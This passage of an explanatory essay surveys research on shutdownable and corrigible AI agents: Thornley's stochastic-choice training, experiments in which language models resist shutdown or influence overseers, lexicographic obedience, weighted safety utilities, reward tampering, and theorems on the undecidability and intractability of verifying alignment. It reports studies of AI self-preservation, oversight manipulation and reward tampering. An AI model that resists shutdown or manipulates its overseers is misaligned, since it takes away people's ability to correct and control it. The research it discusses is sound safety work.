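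The proof requires that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length and better for some. If resisting leaves the agent no worse off at any length, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also covers only resistance to shutdown, not other harmful behaviour. If stealing a company's servers would speed up paperclip production, the agent may steal them and leave the off switch alone. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to align an agent and to make it reliably averse to resisting.

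Sometimes one action is better for short runs and another for long runs. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent then adds up its expected utility for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. In the table, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down.

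Thornley notes that the agent's preferences are complete once it is deployed, because every option then gives every run length some probability. But those preferences violate independence. Suppose lottery P gives either a short run with no facts or a long run with ten, with equal probability, and Q gives either a short run with six facts or a long run with none, also with equal probability. P scores 10 and Q scores 6, so the agent prefers P. Now mix each lottery equally with a third that never yields facts and gives a long run with probability 0.99. Most long runs then contain no facts, so the mixture with P scores only about 3.4, while the mixture with Q, whose facts come only in short runs, scores about 5.9. The agent now prefers the mixture with Q, and independence forbids this reversal.

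### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the best action and repeating it, which gives it a definite preference. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested a different reward function on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. The agent plays the same grid many times. In each round it can press a button that delays shutdown, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, a coin worth c earns it

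λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier rounds had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest coin total it could collect in a run of that length.

Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The other factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, the factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent with a memory could respond by alternating. The best policy for an agent without a memory is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can in either case.

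Two measures show how well this works. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times in ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. If the agent chooses each length half the time, collects everything in short runs and gets half of what it could in long runs, its Usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

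Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, asked whether agents trained this way would behave similarly in new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five by five squares, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of such choices and tested it on 1,000 more, in which the coins were worth more than any in its training.

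| System | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

With the ordinary reward, the language model pressed the button in all 1,000 test cases. With the new reward, it pressed the button and took the larger coin in 436 cases, and took the smaller coin without pressing in the other 564. The grid agents split their choices less evenly. Their Neutrality was about 0.75, the score an agent would get by choosing one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time.

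The new reward also made the grid agents more useful in unfamiliar grids, which surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward had done better in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents with the new reward from fitting the training grids too closely, as random noise often does in machine learning.

These tests measure how evenly an agent spreads its choices, but safety depends on whether it refuses to give anything up for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues came closer to testing this with 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer. Doing so would raise the expected reward but reduce human oversight. The model did it 91 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 47 per cent after the new training. That is a large drop, but a model that had learned to choose at random between two options would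 score about the same. Thornley argues that agents won't choose at random whether to resist, but this assumes that they see the choice as one between lotteries, and this small model may not have done so.

A later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes similar training for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred, the training reduced Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. According to the post, the share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from 59 per cent to 1 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama. An agent that met Thornley's conditions would never make such a sacrifice, so the trained models came closer to meeting those conditions but did not meet them.

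Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST in all circumstances might be as hard as aligning it. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can observe how long a run lasts and reward the agent accordingly, whereas deciding whether an action counts as resistance requires a judgement about what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying her doesn't.

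### What such an agent gives up

Thorstad objects that an agent of this kind can do much worse than an ordinary one. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he'll be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, so he shouldn't pay. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can in a run of each length but ignores that it could make a longer run more likely.

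Suppose the best short run collects coins worth 2 and the best long run collects coins worth 4. An agent that always presses the button for the long run gets 4, and one that chooses each length half the time gets 3 on average. If the long run were worth 1,000, the averages would be 1,000 and 501, and Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. Both agents would still have a Usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

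Thornley had already answered a similar objection, using an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character offers to protect your parked car for ten dollars. Whether or not the windscreen is smashed, you'd rather have kept the money, but you should pay because paying makes damage less likely. According to Thornley, refusing to pay is a mistake only because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. His agent has no corresponding preference for longer runs.

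This shows that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but its user may well prefer 1,000 coins to 2. If she does, an agent that picks the short run half the time isn't aligned with her. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure, Usefulness, isn't what people ordinarily mean by the word. They chose it because an agent that always collected the most coins would have to prefer longer runs, and that preference might lead it to resist shutdown.

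Thornley also argues that the loss would be smaller in practice, because an agent in the real world would choose between lotteries over the same lengths. It would plan sensibly for long runs as well as short ones, much as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

But it would still neglect anything whose only benefit was to keep it running. The paperclip table could also describe a robot that spends the time it needs to make one paperclip on recharging its battery, which raises its chance of a long run from 0.1 to 0.9. If an empty battery counts as shutdown, the robot won't recharge, and its owner gets 1.2 paperclips on average instead of 1.8. She could recharge it herself, or its designers could reward recharging directly, but they would have to anticipate each case.

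Whether the training is worth this drawback depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks existing arguments don't show that the danger is great enough, while Thornley wants protection in case other methods fail.

### People who cannot choose

Designers can also drop completeness from the agent's model of the person it serves while keeping it in the agent's own preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for this using a new version of the off-switch game. The human tells the robot some of her preferences, and the robot learns her utility function from them. The robot then decides whether to act, do nothing or leave the decision to her.

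They prove that if she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she is only boundedly rational (she reasons well within limits but sometimes makes mistakes), it stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility function, rather than making a single best guess as an ordinary neural network does. Representing this uncertainty is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the robot defers.

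Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who are forced to choose between options they can't compare will look boundedly rational to the robot, because their answers can reverse. Sartre's student, for example, might choose the Free French on Monday and his mother on Tuesday. The robot may then trust people's judgement less on the questions they would most want to settle themselves. Developers who train language models usually force a choice too, by making people pick one of two answers.

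Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable and to give the robot a model that can represent that answer. This is a good reason for the robot to keep track of gaps in human preferences, but it doesn't require gaps in the robot's own preferences. In the earlier example of the student, an expected-utility maximiser can know that he has no preference and leave the decision to him.

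### Giving shutdown commands absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues want the agent itself to give up the continuity axiom. They add a shutdown instruction to each of the robot's options and first assume that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent. The robot's utility is then the sum of one number for the task and another for whether it stays on.

This cannot work if the second number, the value of shutting down, is the same whatever the human says. Suppose staying on lets the robot finish a task worth 10. If shutting down is worth less than 10, the robot stays on even when she tells it to shut down, and if it is worth more, the robot shuts down even when she tells it to carry on. The number therefore has to depend on her instruction, above 10 after "shut down" and below 10 after "carry on". Benavoli and colleagues say that this dependence is a simple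 idea but is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

They also want disobedience to be impermissible however valuable the task is, and no finite penalty for disobedience can ensure this if task values have no upper limit. So they use lexicographic preferences, under which the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only when they tie. Benavoli and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for language models, so that the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, always takes priority over what users ask. Some models don't currently behave this way. Benavoli and colleagues report that in the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, moving the shutdown instruction into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist.

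Such a robot violates continuity. It ranks obeying and finishing the task above obeying without finishing it, and ranks both above disobeying. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the robot ranks any gamble with a chance of disobedience, however small, below the middle outcome, and a gamble with no such chance is just the best outcome. The robot therefore has no utility function.

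Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply to the robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe, because the robot cares about obedience itself. Giving up continuity isn't what makes it obey, since the theorem also covers agents that violate continuity. Giving obedience absolute priority removes Thornley's worry that an aversion to resisting might be too weak. His worry that the aversion might be too narrow remains, because the robot still needs a correct idea of which actions count as disobeying.

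### A weighted sum with five parts

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes something similar with five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a sum with finite weights,

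U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

so the agent still maximises expected utility and satisfies continuity.

The weights have to decrease by large enough steps. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and an irreversible action lowers the fourth function by a full point, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Waiting for approval scores 1 on the first function and acting without approval scores −1, so acting loses 14. It can gain at most 8 from the third function, 3 from the fourth and 2 from the task, a total of 13. If an irreversible action lowered the fourth function by only 0.01, that function's weight would have to be above 200.

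Nayebi proves that under these conditions, in one round of a game adapted from Garber and colleagues, an agent following any optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it pursues its task as well as it can. The result holds whatever the human and the agent each know, whereas in the original game an agent with private information might do better by not waiting. But Nayebi assumes much of what people want to achieve, because the agent's utility function directly rewards waiting.

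The agent may also have learned the five functions imperfectly. Nayebi proves that its probability of breaking a safety requirement is then at most a constant times its total error, which is its planning error plus four times the error in its utility function. With the weights above, the constant is 1 + 1/3 + 1, or about 2.3, so if the total error is 0.01, the probability is at most about 2.3 per cent. This single-round guarantee requires the error in the utility function to be small for every possible history, including histories unlike any in training. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and says the remaining problem is the ordinary one of getting enough data and generalising from it.

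An obedient agent may still do harm if nobody stops it. Nayebi shows that obedience and benefit to people are logically independent. The five functions guarantee that the agent's task has a non-negative expected value for people, but only if people always switch the agent off when its action looks worse than shutdown, and shutdown isn't harmful on average.

Nayebi also presents a theorem against agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. The theorem covers environments where shutdown gives a reward of 0 for ever, some catastrophes give positive rewards, and the agent can tamper with its rewards to make them more than twice as high as any it could otherwise get. The agent then does better by tampering than by shutting down. Nayebi concludes that no reward function of this kind meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. But Nayebi's own weighted sum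 also gives each history a single number, so the theorem rules out only rewards with these features, not expected-utility maximisers in general.

### When a large weight is enough

How much an agent gains from having no utility function depends on how its options differ. Suppose a task is worth between 0 and 1 and obeying a shutdown command is worth W. Raising the probability of obedience by d is worth W × d, so an agent that maximises expected utility gives up the whole task whenever d is above 1/W. If W is 1,000, it does so for any increase of more than 0.1 percentage points. A lexicographic agent, which has no utility function, gives up the whole task for any increase, however small.

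If any two of the agent's options have either the same probability of obedience or probabilities that differ by more than 1/W, the two agents put obedience first in exactly the same cases, so people who watched only such choices could not tell which agent they had. Absolute priority is also hard to learn from examples, because a large enough finite weight fits any finite set of choices equally well.

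The difference matters when the task's value has no upper limit. An agent with a W of 1,000 may disobey to take an opportunity worth 5,000, while a lexicographic agent won't. Nayebi avoids this by capping the task's value. A designer who can do the same doesn't need to give up continuity.

Small risks also matter if the agent takes them often. If W is 1,000, the agent will accept a 0.0009 chance of disobeying in order to complete a task worth 1, since the risk lowers its expected utility by only 0.9. If it takes a thousand such risks, and they are independent, it has about a 59 per cent chance of disobeying at least once. A designer can reduce that chance by raising W.

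Absolute priority has the opposite problem, because almost any action could slightly change the probability that the agent obeys. Before starting a task, a lexicographic agent could check its microphone again in case it had missed a command. If each check raised the probability of obedience by one in a billion, the agent would keep checking and never start. An agent with a W of 1,000 would value each check at one millionth of a task and start working.

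A designer could tell the lexicographic agent to ignore differences in probability smaller than, say, 0.001. But the agent would then treat 1 and 0.9995 as equal, and 0.9995 and 0.999 as equal, though it might still prefer 1 to 0.999. Its preferences would violate transitivity, and a series of small steps could lead it to accept a risk it would refuse in one step. The agent could instead require a probability of at least 0.999 and otherwise consider only the task, but then it would not count a drop from 1 to 0.999 as a loss.

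Giving obedience a large weight or absolute priority makes an agent's mistakes about what obedience means more serious. Suppose an agent has learned that obedience means never leaving a shutdown command unanswered. The surest way to achieve this may be to stop people from giving commands. An agent that gives obedience absolute priority would do so however much this harmed them, because no lower-ranked goal could outweigh even a slight gain in what it takes to be obedience.

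## Proving that a given agent is aligned

People want off switches and obedient agents largely because they can't be sure that an agent is aligned. If they could prove that it was, they would have less need to correct it. Several papers claim that computer science rules out such proofs, at least for capable systems.

An agent can be aligned even if nobody can prove it. Suppose a woman wants tea every morning and a robot brings it. Each morning the robot also takes the next even number, starting with 4, and checks whether it is the sum of two prime numbers. If it ever finds one that isn't, it will bring coffee from then on. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is true, the robot will always bring tea, so it is aligned with her. But anyone who proved this would also have proved the conjecture.

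### Rice's theorem

The robot could run any computation in the background, one step each morning, and switch to coffee if the computation ever finished. It would then be aligned if and only if the computation never finishes. So a program that could tell whether any given robot was aligned could also tell whether any given computation would finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every computation, a result called the undecidability of the halting problem. Therefore, no program can test every robot for alignment.

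Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953 to any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. Alignment with the woman is such a property, because a robot that always brings tea has it and a robot that always brings coffee doesn't.

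*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains more directly why no test for alignment can be perfect. If we had a perfect test, we could build a robot that runs it on its own code and serves someone who wants tea. The robot brings coffee if the verdict is "aligned" and tea if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verdict is wrong either way.

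### A test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than people. Their paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and concerns harm rather than alignment. They ask for a procedure that decides, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if the computation finishes, carries out a harmful operation. A general test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

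To extend the argument to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input and that its programming language contains a harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can always stop the machine when it would do harm and always let it act when it would not. They accept that an approximate test could have a very small error rate.

The theorem about arbitrary programs is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for every machine that meets the assumptions. An assistant might run any program a user gives it and print the result, without ever calling the harmful operation. Nobody could predict in every case whether the assistant would finish, but a programmer could easily check that it never calls that operation. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the halting problem that any sufficiently expressive AI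 system will behave undecidably. The same reply applies, because a system's safety can be easy to check even when other questions about the system are undecidable.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes a more general objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that the consequences of complex programs may still be hard to foresee in practice.

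Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that formal proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine built to help with epidemics or climate change can't be that restricted. This prediction about useful machines may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but even he accepts that they can verify a noughts-and-crosses program from its source code.

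### Checking an agent line by line

Suppose an agent chooses for the patient among the options her clinic has in stock. These may include the treatment that cures seven times in ten, worth 0.7 to her, and the drug that sometimes does nothing, worth 0.68. She can always go without treatment, which is worth 0.6.

| In stock | Treatment | Drug | No change | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 0.6 | No change |
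| Treatment only | 0.7 | – | 0.6 | Treatment |
| Drug only | – | 0.68 | 0.6 | Drug |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.6 | Treatment |

In every line, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The four lines cover every situation it can face, so checking them proves that it is aligned with a patient whose utilities and probabilities produce these numbers. If it chose the drug in the last line, the check would reveal the mistake, which would lower her expected utility by 0.02.

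The proof is only as good as the numbers in it. If she really valued no change at 0.75, every line would still match the stated utility function, but she would want the agent to decline both options. (Learning her utilities from her behaviour is a separate problem.)

With 30 treatments that might each be in or out of stock, the table would have more than a billion lines. But the agent could be a short program that calculates the expected utility of each treatment in stock and chooses the one with the highest. A proof that the program does this correctly would cover any number of treatments.

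Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts that designers have proved to have some property, and combining those parts only in ways that preserve it. In one of their examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last step replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, its output will always be between 0 and 1, as a probability must be, whatever the rest of the network does.

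Some researchers also want AI systems to halt, meaning that they finish computing. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and if its input has L bits, a tester can check all 2ᴸ inputs. Testers can sometimes save work by checking together a group of inputs to which the network applies the same linear formula. But an agent that calls a network in a loop may never finish unless its designers limit the number of steps.

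The peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* published the paper as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The title is slightly too strong, because halting is not enough if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The tea robot finishes its work every morning, yet no program can test all robots of its kind, because the switch to coffee might come on any later morning. A limit on the total number of steps solves the problem. If a robot shuts down for good after 10,000 mornings, a tester can simulate every one of those mornings.

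Melo and colleagues point out that such limits make alignment decidable but don't make an agent aligned, and that the check may still take too long. They suggest designing systems with around 2⁸⁰ possibilities to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a computer checking a billion possibilities a second would still need about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰.

### When checking takes too long

Real computers have finite memory, so the practical obstacle to proving that an agent is aligned is time rather than undecidability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, argues that checking the safety of a fixed finite system is decidable but, in the worst case, intractable.

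In *The Alignment Trap*, also a preprint, Yao (2025) counts a policy as perfectly safe if it causes no harm on any possible input. Yao assumes that the AI system can represent any yes-or-no function on a given finite set of inputs, and looks for guarantees that hold in the worst case.

The proof turns logical formulas into policies. Given any formula, such as "A or not A", we can build a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for the values in that input. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all values. Checking whether a formula is true for all values is coNP-complete. One counterexample shows that it isn't, but trying every combination of values is impractical, since a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them. Nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

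Yao extends the result to policies that may sometimes fail, but only if the permitted failure rate is below the smallest possible nonzero rate. If all inputs count equally, one bad input gives a failure rate of about one in a billion for a policy that reads 30 bits, and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for one that reads 100 bits.

Yao thinks society will require failure rates of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems, and argues that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the range of failure rates that the theorem covers shrinks as the input gets longer. For the 100-bit policy, one in a billion is far outside that range, so a tester could learn a lot from random inputs. If she drew three billion from the conditions in which people would use the system and none caused a failure, she could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in a billion.

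Yao also makes wider claims that the coNP result doesn't support, such as that making machine learning safe involves a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, and Yao argues that the examples needed to teach safety would require such a list. But a short rule, such as "accept a treatment if its chance of cure is above 0.6", can cover infinitely many cases that nobody has listed.

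Simple cases contradict another claim, that safe networks have measure zero among all possible networks, so that a random choice of parameters would almost never produce one. For example, if a network multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a single weight, and only outputs above 1 are harmful, every weight up to 1 is safe.

### Testing without looking inside

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, the independent researcher Agarwal (2026) gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and calls it aligned if the score is close enough to 1. The score depends on what the system does across all possible inputs, which may be infinite in number. Ideally, a test for alignment would be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never fails an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the system's size). Agarwal argues that a test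 can have any two of these properties but not all three.

One of Agarwal's two proofs combines known results. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, so no test has all three properties unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. For architectures that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out such a test altogether. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

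Agarwal's other proof is about finite testing. If one of the patient's agents gives "no change" a utility of 0.6 and another gives it 0.601, they answer every test the same way unless a test falls between those numbers. If none does and only one agent is aligned, a tester who must never pass a misaligned agent has to fail both. Nine evenly spaced tests between 0 and 1 leave gaps of 0.1, and adding tests narrows the gaps, but no finite number of tests closes them.

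This argument assumes that the tester sees only the agent's answers. A tester who could read the agent's code could compare the number 0.6 in it with the patient's utility, and this test would be sound, complete and very quick. Agarwal illustrates the proof with a system whose only parameter is a threshold, so reading that parameter would be enough to test that system too. People can rarely predict what a large network will do by reading its parameters, but the NP-hardness result already describes that computational difficulty.

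Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. Interval bound propagation, a fast method that calculates bounds on each unit's value, certified this for up to 49 per cent of the region but was inconclusive for 64 per cent or more. The method is sound, but its bounds can be too wide because it ignores connections between units. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, it bounds their difference between −1 and 1, although the difference is always 0. The experiment therefore shows the limits of one fast method. Exact methods are slower, but Agarwal says they are practical for moderate-sized components.

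### From hard cases to "not solvable"

Großmann cites both Yao and Agarwal to argue that alignment is unsolvable, even when people have agreed on a target. The theorems establish that no procedure can correctly judge every program and that, under standard assumptions, no fast procedure can correctly judge every network. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that people may solve narrow alignment problems, but he infers that reliably building or certifying an aligned system for open-ended use is generally infeasible. He defends the focus on worst cases by saying that a guarantee must hold in rare and difficult conditions.

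This defence is mistaken because a guarantee for one agent must cover every input that agent could receive, whereas the theorems concern whether a verifier can judge every agent it could receive. The proof about the clinic's agent covers all of that agent's inputs without settling Goldbach's conjecture. The theorems also limit our ability to recognise aligned agents, not our ability to build them.

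Großmann's arguments about practice are stronger. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann replies that its guarantees would hold only if the model and specification were right. The same is true of the clinic's agent. If the treatment really cures only half the time, a correct check of the table would still approve an agent that harms the patient too often. Großmann also points out that rare failures add up over many uses.

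These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove impossibility. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible". The word can mean that somebody has proved from stated assumptions that a thing can't be done, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Großmann's theorems support calling a universal test impossible in the first sense, but his conclusion about alignment in open-ended use relies on the second.

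Großmann's other main claim is that alignment would not be sufficient, because agents that are each aligned can cause harm together. He worries, for example, that AI makes it easy to overwhelm public offices with applications. Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents can each do this, and that doing it raises the owner's utility by 3 and lowers the other person's by 5. If each agent serves only its owner, both do it, and Ann and Ben each end up with −2 instead of 0. A proof that each agent was aligned with its owner would not prevent this. A single agent that gave both people's utilities equal weight would not do it, but Großmann would answer that the same problem returns when that agent deals with outsiders. He also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than individual agents, though he acknowledges that none of the experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned.

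### Any decision rule

None of these results assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, so it also covers agents that follow rules, agents with preferential gaps and agents that put obedience before everything else. For example, proving that an agent always obeys a shutdown command means ruling out a hidden computation that would make it disobey one day. The results also hold when preferences are fixed, as they are for the woman who wants tea every morning.

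The successful proofs don't depend on the decision rule either. The clinic's agent would pass the same check whether it calculated expected utilities, followed four written instructions or looked up its answers in the table.
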